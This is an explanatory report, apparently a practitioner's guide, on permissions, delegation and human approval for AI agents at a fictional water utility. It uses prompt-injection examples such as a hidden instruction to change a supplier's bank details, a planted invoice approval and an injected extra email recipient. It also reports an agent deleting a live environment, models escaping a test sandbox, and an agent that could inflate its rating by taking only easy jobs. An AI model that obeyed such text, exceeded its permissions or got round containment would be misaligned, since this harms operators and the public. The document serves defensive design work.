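1. **Name the losses and hazards.** For Eastmere, one loss is illness among customers, and one hazard that could lead to it is low pressure in the mains. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, inverting a hazard gives a constraint, which here is that the pressure must stay above a set minimum.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The drawing shows who or what gives commands to the pumps and what information comes back. At Eastmere it reveals that the agent sees the pumps' sensor readings when it changes a speed, but not the maintenance calendar.
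3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask in what circumstances it would create a hazard. They consider four types of error.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The agent might slow the pump because it cannot see the calendar, or because the calendar is out of date. These need different remedies.

| Type of error | Example at Eastmere | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
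| Not acting when action is needed | The agent places no hypochlorite order when the tank reaches 3,000 litres | The stock system alerts a buyer if no order follows within a day |
| Acting when it is unsafe | It slows the duty pump while the standby is out of service | The controller refuses unless the standby is ready |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | It stops the duty pump before the standby is up to speed | The standby's flow meter must confirm the flow first |
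| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It leaves a pump at its slow night speed into the morning | The slow setting expires at 5 a.m. |

A list of an agent's possible actions tends to leave out the harm it could do by failing to act, such as by not placing a necessary order. Limits on the agent's orders can't catch this failure because they apply only to orders it places.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools. In its example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with it. The agent's email to a colleague then reveals the appointment, even though each tool worked correctly. Doshi and colleagues derive two rules from the losses they want to prevent: no email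 may contain details that are private from its recipient, and every change must lead to one email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would then block some sequences of tool calls, require others, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest.

The team tested the idea in a formal model. An automated search quickly found leaks when the model had no rules, but found none when the rules were in place. This is a proof about a small model rather than a trial in an office. The rules also depend on accurate labels for which data are private.

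A simpler rule may address much of the risk of leaks. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats every later function that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The software would have required approval in all 29, while a rule that only separates reading from writing would have done so in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the cruder rule produced. It flagged all 11 additional attacks because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of sequence.

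*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm that agents do when attackers manipulate them. It reserves its top level for sequences in which each step is more severe than the last, such as copying data out and then deleting the original. That definition would miss an agent that books both pumps at a plant for service on the same day, because the two bookings are equally mild. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would find this problem, but it takes a lot of skilled labour, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) acknowledges. A small utility could start with the actions that affect the same pump, tank or main.

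### Where AI belongs in an industrial network

Changing a pump setting or the chlorine dose also differs from the other four actions because it reaches into operational technology. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to divide an industrial company's networks into levels, from the equipment at the bottom to the business systems at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written with eight other agencies in the United States and abroad, uses the model to show where different kinds of AI are typically found.

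| Purdue level | What is there | AI in the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and pumps | None running here; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control screens for one process | Predictive models that warn operators of early faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
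| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Large language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

Language models thus belong mainly at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the control network. The agencies prefer that the control network push data out, so that the AI never needs permanent access to that network. Eastmere's sensor history should reach the agent this way.

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. Language models can invent plausible falsehoods, so the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can also escalate before operators know about it.

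The argument from delay is a weaker case for human approval. An AI system may be too slow for a process that needs a response within a second, but waiting for a person makes it slower still. Delay is a reason to leave fast control to conventional controllers, which most works already have and to which any AI-enabled process should be able to return if the AI fails. A person has time to review slower decisions, such as tonight's pump speeds. The agencies also advise "limiting" such control rather than banning it, and their examples include small predictive models inside local controllers, which are very different from a language model that also reads suppliers' emails.

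### The authority table

An autonomy ceiling is the most independence an agent may ever have for a class of actions, however good its record. Eastmere sets the ceiling from the class's worst score. A class that scores 1 may rise to step 5, where the agent reports only exceptions, and a class that scores 2 may rise to step 4, where people review finished actions. A class that scores 3 may go no higher than step 3, where a person must approve each action first, and a class that scores 4 may go no higher than step 2, where the agent only advises. The ceiling for the chlorine dose also follows the agencies' advice on safety decisions, because a person decides on the new dose and enters it.

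| Action class | Worst score | Permitted now | Ceiling | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensor history | 1 | Step 5 | Step 5 | Control systems manager | 31 December 2027 |
| Drafting a work order | 2 | Step 4 | Step 4 | Maintenance manager | 30 June 2027 |
| Scheduling pump maintenance | 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Maintenance manager | 30 June 2027 |
| Buying chemicals: routine order | 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Treatment manager | 31 March 2027 |
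| Buying chemicals: any other order | 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Treatment manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Changing a pump setting | 3 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Network manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Changing the chlorine dose | 4 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Treatment manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Anything not listed | Unscored | Not permitted | Not permitted | Operations director | None |

Eastmere's working copy also names each owner and their deputy. A dangerous sequence of actions is scored by its combined effect, so while the standby pump is out of service, the agent may advise on slowing the duty pump but may not slow it itself.

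A good record can move an action from its permitted step up to its ceiling, but no further. The ceiling should change only when the action is redefined, as when Eastmere separated routine orders from the rest. The head of compliance must agree to any redefinition, because it is also the easiest way to get round the rule. Where possible, software that the agent cannot alter should enforce the ceiling, as Hsu and colleagues propose for the platforms banks use to build their agents.

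### Zeltser's matrix, and permissions based on reversibility

Eastmere's table resembles one that the cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser published in August. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives each workflow a row and divides an agent's actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. The row records how independently the agent may perform each class of action, who answers for it, where a person can step in, what risk remains, and what would prompt a review of the decision. For example, an agent that cleans up firewall rules may disable an unused rule on its own but needs an engineer's approval to delete it. Zeltser's expiry policy is worth copying. Every row expires, and unless someone renews it, the agent again needs a person's approval for any action it had been taking alone.

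The five classes are quick to apply and suit office software well, but they work less well for a physical process. Zeltser classes an action as a write rather than a delete if the agent can undo every change within the same system. An agent can return a chlorine dose to its old value in the dosing system, so changing the dose is a write, like correcting a typing error in a work order. Zeltser's method accounts for the difference between them by also weighing how much damage a mistake could do and whether people can undo it faster than the damage spreads. At a water utility, those two questions determine nearly all of the sorting, so it seems better to build the classes on them from the start.

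Zeltser disagrees with Waghmare and Sufi about whether a backup can lower an action's class. For Zeltser it never can, because one day the saved copy will be missing or out of date. Waghmare and Sufi allow a lower class if the software confirms before each action that it has saved the earlier state, and they return to the stricter class if it hasn't. Their approach is more exact, but Zeltser's is safer for an operator that doesn't test its backups often. Restoring even a good copy can do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files to their earlier state, they erased whatever other people had written since. Zeltser's rule still allows a good safeguard to justify more autonomy, as long as the table records it as a safeguard.

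Agents that read outside material need stricter controls, because an attacker can hide instructions in that material. For these agents, Zeltser would require approval for every action that is costly or hard to reverse, or set tighter limits on such actions. Eastmere's agent reads suppliers' catalogues and emails, which is another reason for the narrow definition of a routine order.

Many organisations instead set permissions by the sensitivity of the data. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, an opinion piece, argues that hospitals have spent decades controlling who may see what, and that these controls cannot capture the risk of an agent that acts. Hughes would ask whether people can reverse the action, whether it affects a live system of record, and how far it spreads before a person sees it. Eastmere's pump settings support the argument. Any employee may look at a pump's speed,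 so a scheme based on confidentiality would give it little protection, but changing the speed can cut off a town's water.

The sensitivity of data still matters because nobody can undo a disclosure. Eastmere's list of customers who depend on home dialysis would score 1 on every count if the agent could read it but not send anything out. If the agent could also send email, it could permanently expose those customers' medical needs. The severity score should therefore reflect the sensitivity of the data whenever an agent can both read the data and pass them on.

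## Giving the agent an identity and narrow permissions

Eastmere's authority table has no effect until software enforces it. Operators usually enforce such a table with role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to roles and gives them to any person or agent who holds the role. RBAC was designed for human staff, and an operator has to add a good deal to it before relying on it for agents.

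### Roles, sessions and separation of duties

David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn proposed RBAC in 1992, and Ravi Sandhu and colleagues published the best-known family of models in 1996. The basic model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A permission allows an operation on an object, such as creating a purchase order. Two relations connect the sets:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, lists which users hold which roles.
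- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, lists which permissions belong to which roles.

A session is one period of use, such as the time between logging in and logging out. It belongs to a single user, who activates some or all of the roles they hold. If roles(s) is the set of active roles in session s, the user has these permissions during that session:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

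Fuller versions also let a senior role inherit the permissions of a junior one. The main attraction is easier administration. When a buyer leaves Eastmere, someone removes one role instead of separate permissions in a dozen systems.

RBAC can also enforce separation of duties, the rule that no single person or agent may complete every step of a sensitive transaction. In the standard that Ferraiolo, Sandhu and others proposed in 2001, an administrator names a set of conflicting roles and a number n of at least two. Static separation means that no user may hold n or more of those roles. Dynamic separation lets a user hold them all but not activate n or more in the same session.

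Suppose the conflicting roles are ordering chemicals and approving orders, and n is two. Under static separation nobody at Eastmere can hold both roles, which makes it hard for a small department to cover for the approver in August. Dynamic separation solves that problem, but a buyer could place an order, log out, log back in as the approver and approve it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original paper has a better rule for payments, which is that nobody may authorise a payment they initiated, even in a different session. To enforce this, the software has to record who took each step. Eastmere needs this rule because an agent can open a new session in a fraction of a second.

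### What agents change

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) identifies a hidden assumption in RBAC, that software running under a role behaves as the role's designers expect. A conventional reordering program makes only the requests its programmers wrote. Its role may permit far more, but permissions the program never uses do little harm. An agent chooses its requests as it works, and can use any permission in its role. An operator that gives an agent the old program's role may therefore be giving it much more power than the program had in practice.

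The permissions an agent needs depend partly on the method it chooses. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent can prepare a report from confidential records on the company's own computers or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions fitted exactly to the second method would be excessive, because the first also produces the report without disclosing the records.

An agent may also work for several people at once, while an RBAC session belongs to one user. It may create further agents to handle parts of a job, and limiting each agent separately doesn't limit the job as a whole. Wei and Xiong note that if two agents may each make one purchase, they will make two. Finally, RBAC checks each permission separately, so it would let an agent read Eastmere's list of dialysis patients and then send an email if its role included both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and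 Zhang, 2026) surveys possible remedies, including Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if someone has written adequate restrictions and the system decides requests one at a time.

### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

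The procurement agent in the six agencies' guidance, which has overly broad access, is a deputy of this kind. Suppose an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, such as a currency converter. The attacker cannot log in to the finance system, but can plant a request to approve an invoice in the tool's output, which the agent reads. The agent passes the request on. The finance system confirms that the agent may approve payments, and pays. This breaks none of the finance system's rules, because they cover the agent's permissions but not the source of the request. Other agents that rely on the procurement agent then accept the payment as genuine.

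In a simpler scenario from the same guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access almost everywhere, so it deletes the logs. Checking the employee's own rights would have prevented this. That check might not prevent the procurement fraud, because the attacker's request arrives during a job that a real finance manager started, and the manager is allowed to approve payments. To catch the fraud, the system also has to check whether paying that invoice is part of the job.

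### Building up the restrictions

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys and recorded in a trusted registry. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and the operator should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. If several agents share one login, anyone who steals it can impersonate all of them, and the operator can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the rest.

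The guidance also recommends separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. Eastmere splits its purchasing agent into three. A reader goes through catalogues and suppliers' emails but cannot buy or send anything. A coordinator determines what each works needs. An order agent submits orders and never sees an email. They communicate through a form with fields for the works, the product code and the number of units, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot pass from one agent to the next. Adding a "notes" field would make that possible again, and the form does not prevent wrong numbers.

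Splitting the work also provides less separation of duties than it appears to. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve together. But if they all run on the same model, they may well all misread the catalogue in the same way. Two people in the same office can also make the same mistake, but this is probably less likely because they are not copies of each other.

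An agent's authority for any request should be no greater than the overlap of three sets:

authority = agent's role ∩ requester's rights ∩ task

The agent's role keeps it away from systems it never needs, even when the chief executive makes the request. The requester's rights stop employees from using the agent to do what they may not do themselves, and the task excludes unrelated actions. Some jobs, such as an order triggered by a low tank level at 3 a.m., have no requester. For these, the treatment manager grants a standing authority in advance, which expires on the date in the authority table.

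Delegation means passing some of one's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types:

| Type of delegation | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything the person may do |
| Scoped | Only some actions or resources |
| Conditional | Use only in stated circumstances, such as on the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | Passing the authority on a fixed number of times, or never |
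| Temporal | Use only until a stated time |
| Group | Use only if several people authorise it |

A critical service should avoid full delegation, which in effect lets the agent impersonate a member of staff. Eastmere combines scoped and temporal delegation, and limits the depth of delegation so that the coordinator can delegate to the order agent but the order agent can't delegate to anyone. Each step may only remove permissions or add conditions. Wei and Xiong prove by induction that no agent in the chain can then exceed the original grant, provided that software checks the whole grant at every step. Checking only a label such as "purchasing" is not enough, because the label omits the conditions.

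Credentials should be short-lived. The agencies recommend issuing them just in time for high-impact actions and letting them expire when the job is done. Wei and Xiong would go further and keep passwords away from agents altogether by having a separate program hold them and make the approved call. Eastmere issues the order agent a credential that covers one order from one supplier and lasts ten minutes. A person has to approve these orders, so the ten minutes start after the approval. Otherwise the credential could expire before the order was approved, and someone would soon make it last much longer.

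A policy decision point is a component outside the agent that allows or refuses each requested action. It should check every call, since someone may have withdrawn the agent's authority since the last one, and refuse any call that no rule covers. The agent must also be unable to bypass it. If Eastmere's order agent could open a browser and buy from the supplier's public website, it could avoid the checks on the purchasing system.

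Agents need cumulative limits as well as limits on single actions, because a hundred small orders can do as much damage as one large order. Suppose Eastmere's agents may spend £20,000 a week in total and have spent £18,000. Two works each need an order costing £1,500. If the software checks both orders before recording either, each appears to fit within the remaining £2,000, and the total reaches £21,000. Wei and Xiong propose checking the budget and reserving the money in one indivisible step. The sum of reserved and spent money starts within the limit, and the software accepts a reservation only if the sum stays there. Spending reserved money doesn't change the sum, so it never exceeds the limit, however many agents share the budget.

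When a supplier's website doesn't respond, the agent may try again without knowing whether the first order went through. Both attempts should therefore carry the same reference number, and the supplier should ignore the duplicate. The limit also has to apply across tasks, or an agent could split one purchase into five tasks and get five budgets. Eastmere should set cumulative limits in litres as well as pounds. A limit that blocks a necessary order can leave a tank short, so each refusal should alert a buyer.

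Finally, an agent must not be able to change its own permissions. The agencies prohibit this outright, and also bar agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Indirect routes are easier to overlook. An agent can widen its authority without changing its permissions if it can edit the approved supplier list or the table of container sizes that the decision point uses.

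### One purchase, check by check

On the Monday after the supplier switched from 1,000-litre containers to 100-litre drums, which cost £60 each, a shift supervisor asks the agent for the usual hypochlorite order. The coordinator decides on five units, and the order agent submits the order. A buyer later corrects it to fifty.

| Check | Eastmere's rule | Five drums: 500 litres, £300 | Fifty drums: 5,000 litres, £3,000 |
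|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The order agent's key is in the registry | Pass | Pass |
| Role | The agent may submit orders for treatment chemicals | Pass | Pass |
| Requester | This person may request chemicals for this works | Pass | Pass |
| Task | One routine order: usual supplier, 4,000 to 6,000 litres, no other order in the past week | Refused | Pass |
| Cumulative limit | At most £20,000 a week for all nine works | Not reached | Pass; £3,000 reserved |
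| Approval | A person agrees to this exact order | Not reached | Approved |
| Credential | Valid for this order, for ten minutes | Not issued | Issued and used |

The refusal works only because the purchasing system calculates the volume itself, using the container size in the supplier's current catalogue. If the order agent supplied the volume, it would report 5,000 litres and the order would pass. The old £5,000 cap still applies to each order, but both versions of the order are well below it.

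Eastmere sends the refused order to a buyer and doesn't let the agent try again. An agent told "below 4,000 litres" might simply raise the number until the order passed, perhaps to forty drums, without anyone finding out why the first figure was wrong. The buyer sees the new container size, asks for fifty drums, and warns the other eight works. Since the buyer made this request, a colleague approves it.

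That afternoon the reader opens an email that appears to come from the supplier. Hidden text in the email instructs the reader to change the account Eastmere sends payments to. Even if the reader follows this instruction, its request fails at the role check, because none of the three agents may change a supplier's bank details.

### Permissions for resources and permissions for effects

Researchers published several designs for this kind of control in 2026. They agree that every agent needs a distinct identity and that authority should only shrink as agents pass it on. They differ over what a permission should describe.

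Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, describe relationships between people, agents and resources. Their software adds agents to an organisation's existing rules without changing what any person may do. An agent can open a file only if a chain of delegation leads back to a person who may open it, and only if the agent is working in an area that includes the file. Ibrahim and Li prove that both conditions hold whenever the system allows an agent access.

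Tests on made-up data modelled on Google Drive and Slack also measured how much the extra checks slow a system down. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median time for a check rose from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower than the median, but the delay would not matter for a purchase order. The tests did not include attacks on an agent.

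Permission to use a resource does little to limit what an agent does with it. Eastmere's order agent needs permission to create orders, and that permission also covers an order for five drums. Wei and Xiong would instead define permissions by their effects: what an agent reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes and what it spends. In their example, an agent is allowed to send a summary to Alice, and a document it reads contains the words "also copy finance-bob". Permission to send email would allow the agent to copy finance-bob, but permission to disclose this summary to Alice would not, even if the agent tried to follow the document's instruction. Eastmere's rule about 4,000 to 6,000 litres is a permission of this kind.

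The difficulty is that someone has to write down everything a tool call could cause, and keep that description current when the vendor updates the tool. If the description is wrong, the guarantee fails without warning. Wei and Xiong accept that nobody can fully prove such descriptions for outside services, and they have not measured their design in use. They compared it with 55 recent systems and found none that covered all five of its parts. Shared limits and revocation across services were the least developed. They cite one encouraging result for delegation, from a technical report on a system called cA2A. Its developers checked 5,400 generated chains of delegation, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

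*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, varies permissions with the stakes. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In critical infrastructure, they would get access only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate. Highly rated agents would also work with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could improve its rating by accepting only easy jobs, which is a good reason for Eastmere to keep autonomy ceilings that an agent's record cannot raise.

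For a utility, Ibrahim and Li's approach seems enough for reading and drafting. Describing effects takes more work but is worth it for the few actions that spend money, send data out or move equipment. Both approaches are well ahead of common practice. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet. About 41% required no authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting software limited access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

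### NIST's work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually settle some of these design questions. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on how to limit the damage from malicious instructions. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes the demonstration project as still being planned. By June, NIST had released a summary of the comments and planned to publish further material piece by piece, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

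NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. In August 2025 it proposed five for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. These could be more immediately useful to Eastmere than the concept paper, because an overlay specifies which controls to select. Eastmere needn't wait for either, since registries, short-lived credentials and policy decision points all existed before AI agents did.

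### Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. They said the agent had concluded that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions as the operator, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

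Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

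Amazon and the employees therefore agree that the access settings were wrong and that an AI tool was involved, but they disagree about whether there was a second outage. The employees described one involving another AI tool, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The public evidence doesn't settle this, since the employees are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro.

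A separate dispute over outages in Amazon's retail business followed in March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in several incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting, and that Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

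Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the environment, which is a reason not to give an agent an engineer's role. A narrower role without the power to delete live systems would probably have prevented the outage, and requiring a second person's approval might have. Calling the outage "user error" also leaves out that the agent chose to delete the environment when the engineer's permissions presumably allowed gentler repairs.

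### Whether permissions matter more than alignment

Wei and Xiong maintain that the "control plane" for AI agents is authorization rather than model alignment. A control plane is the part of a system that governs what the other parts may do, and alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. The argument for this is that nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave, particularly when it reads text written by an attacker. A policy decision point doesn't read that text. If it works properly, a model that has been fooled or has bad aims of its own still can't exceed its permissions. Eastmere can also test a rule about litres far more thoroughly than it can test a model's intentions.

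However, permissions cannot stop a bad choice among allowed actions. An agent that may order between 4,000 and 6,000 litres could order 4,000 every time during a heatwave, when the works needs 6,000. It could also put off an order until the tank is nearly empty, or place none at all. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that if a grant names both Alice and Bob as possible recipients, a malicious document may still influence which of them receives the summary.

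Enforcement can also fail, and a badly aligned model is more likely to look for flaws in it. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment exploited a flaw in the software meant to contain them. More capable models can find more such flaws, so alignment is still necessary even with strong permissions. But Wei and Xiong are right that an operator should build permissions first, because an operator like Eastmere can narrow a role this week but has little influence over how a developer trains its model.

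Tighter grants leave the agent less room for bad choices but also less to do. Wei and Xiong show that if a grant fixes every detail, malicious text can't cause actions outside the grant, although it can still affect whether and when the agent takes the granted ones. An agent with such a grant does little more than a conventional reordering program would. For routine hypochlorite orders, Eastmere should seriously consider using a conventional program and keeping the agent for work that needs judgement, such as spotting that a supplier has changed its containers.

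## Placing human approval where it works

Even with narrow permissions, Eastmere's agent can propose some orders and settings that nobody wants it to decide alone, so the authority table requires a person to approve them. Approval points are easy to add because most agent products already include them. But an approver who has 200 requests to get through and sees little more than a button adds almost no safety.

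### Who decides, and who approves

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Some products also let the agent ask for help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, Microsoft's Agent Framework allows this when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. It is useful for an agent to request approvals beyond those that fixed rules require, but it should never skip a required one, because it may be confident and wrong. Eastmere's agent, for example, had no reason to question five units of hypochlorite, the number in every past order.

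An approver needs knowledge, authority and time. Suppose the agent proposes buying 8,000 litres of hypochlorite for one works in a July heatwave, instead of the usual 5,000. A buyer can check the price and the supplier. A treatment supervisor is more likely to know that hypochlorite loses strength faster in warm storage, so a heatwave is a bad time to stock up. Eastmere therefore lets buyers approve routine orders and sends the rest to the duty treatment supervisor, who can refuse without asking a manager and has time set aside for reviewing requests. Hospitals and airlines also have to reserve some approvals for licensed staff.

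As with payments, nobody should approve their own request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. A supervisor who is waiting for chlorine wants the request approved, so a supervisor at a different works should decide.

### What the request has to show

The request for 8,000 litres might look like this:

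| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Buy 80 drums of 100 litres (8,000 litres) from the usual supplier for £4,800 |
| Reason for asking | Outside the routine range of 4,000 to 6,000 litres |
| Evidence | 3,000 litres in stock; forecast use of 600 litres a day, against the usual 500 |
| Alternatives | Buy 5,000 litres now and more next week; buy nothing yet |
| Effect of delay | Stock lasts five days and delivery takes two, so the decision can wait three days |

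The supervisor should be able to change the order as well as approve or refuse it. A changed order is a new action, so it has to pass all the permission checks again. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends separating the refusal of one action from a ban on the whole approach. The supervisor could then refuse just this order, or tell the agent to stop building up stocks for heatwaves.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of a request matters. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't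 know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
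| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last screen's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Real approvers rarely face a queue where half the requests are unsafe, so they are probably less alert than these volunteers. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

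A statement of the combined effect still seems worth copying, since it also saved time. When Eastmere's agent asks to slow a duty pump, the screen should show that the standby pump is out of service until Thursday. This has to come from the maintenance system, because an agent that overlooked the conflict would also omit it from its summary.

### If nobody answers

The supervisor may be busy with a burst main when a request arrives, so every request needs a deadline and a default if nobody answers. The agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain, and silence should never count as approval. But a chemical order can safely wait only so long, and Eastmere has three days to decide on the hypochlorite. It gives the duty supervisor four hours, then alerts a deputy, and after a day phones the treatment manager. If nobody has decided after two days, a buyer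 orders the usual 5,000 litres by phone, without the agent.

A request to change a pump's speed expires if nobody answers within ten minutes, because the flow may have changed by then. The pump normally keeps its current speed, but the slow night speed ends at 5 a.m. whether or not anyone answers. The right default when nobody answers depends on the action, and Eastmere records one for each class of action in its authority table.

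### Approving the exact action

A clear approval screen is little use if the agent can then do something other than what the person approved. European payment rules address this problem by making the authentication code for an online payment valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. It argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that follows.

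Eastmere can do this with a gateway, a program between the agent and the purchasing system that the agent cannot alter:

1. The gateway turns the proposed order into a fixed record of the supplier, product, container size, quantity, price and delivery address.
2. It builds the approver's screen from that record. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as unverified.
3. The supervisor's approval applies to that record alone, works once and expires after ten minutes.
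4. Just before sending the order, the gateway compares it with the record. If anything differs, the gateway cancels the order and asks again.

The comparison can use a hash function, which turns a record into a short fingerprint. The gateway sends an order only if its fingerprint matches that of the record the supervisor approved.

The last check matters because an attacker may wait for the approval before making a change. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that swaps the recipient of a payment just after the user clicks "approve". It proposes comparing the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser.

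Conditions can also change while the order stays the same. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), therefore cancels an approval if the relevant conditions have changed. Suppose a supervisor approves five 1,000-litre containers moments before the supplier's catalogue switches to drums. The order still reads "five units", but the container size no longer matches the record, so the gateway stops it. Eastmere has to choose these conditions carefully. The tank level changes every minute, so an approval tied to the exact level would lapse before anyone could use it. A better condition is "at or below 3,000 litres, with no other order since".

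Many products lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. Of the eight they could test for changes after approval, four allowed the agent's action to be changed. They also asked 15 language models to approve or refuse an agent's email that sent a report to its user's boss and a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 approved when they saw the agent's own description, which omitted the copy, and all 15 refused when they saw a screen that trusted software had built from the actual email. The test didn't include people, who might do better or worse, but they too would be unable to object to a recipient they weren't shown.

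### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose Eastmere ignored its authority table and required approval for everything the agent changes, and this came to 240 requests in an eight-hour shift. One request would arrive every two minutes. If a proper review takes four minutes, the work needed is:

240 × 4 minutes = 960 minutes = 16 hours

Eastmere would need two approvers working without breaks to review every request. A single approver would have half the time needed for each one. If only the riskiest tenth needed approval, the 24 reviews would take 96 minutes, which a supervisor could fit into a shift.

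Now suppose that 1% of the 240 requests are wrong and that approvers catch 60% of the errors:

errors that pass = 240 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.96

About one error would pass per shift, even though a person had approved every action.

Reviewing fewer requests may not reduce the number of errors that pass. A supervisor with only 24 requests might catch 90% of the errors among them, but the other 216 requests get no review. If errors are spread evenly, about 2.2 would now pass per shift. That number falls below 0.96 only if the riskiest tenth of requests contains more than two-thirds of the errors. Eastmere sorts actions by possible harm, not by how likely they are to be wrong, so it should expect more errors to pass but fewer serious ones, and rely on spending limits and later review to deal with the rest.

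### How carefully people look

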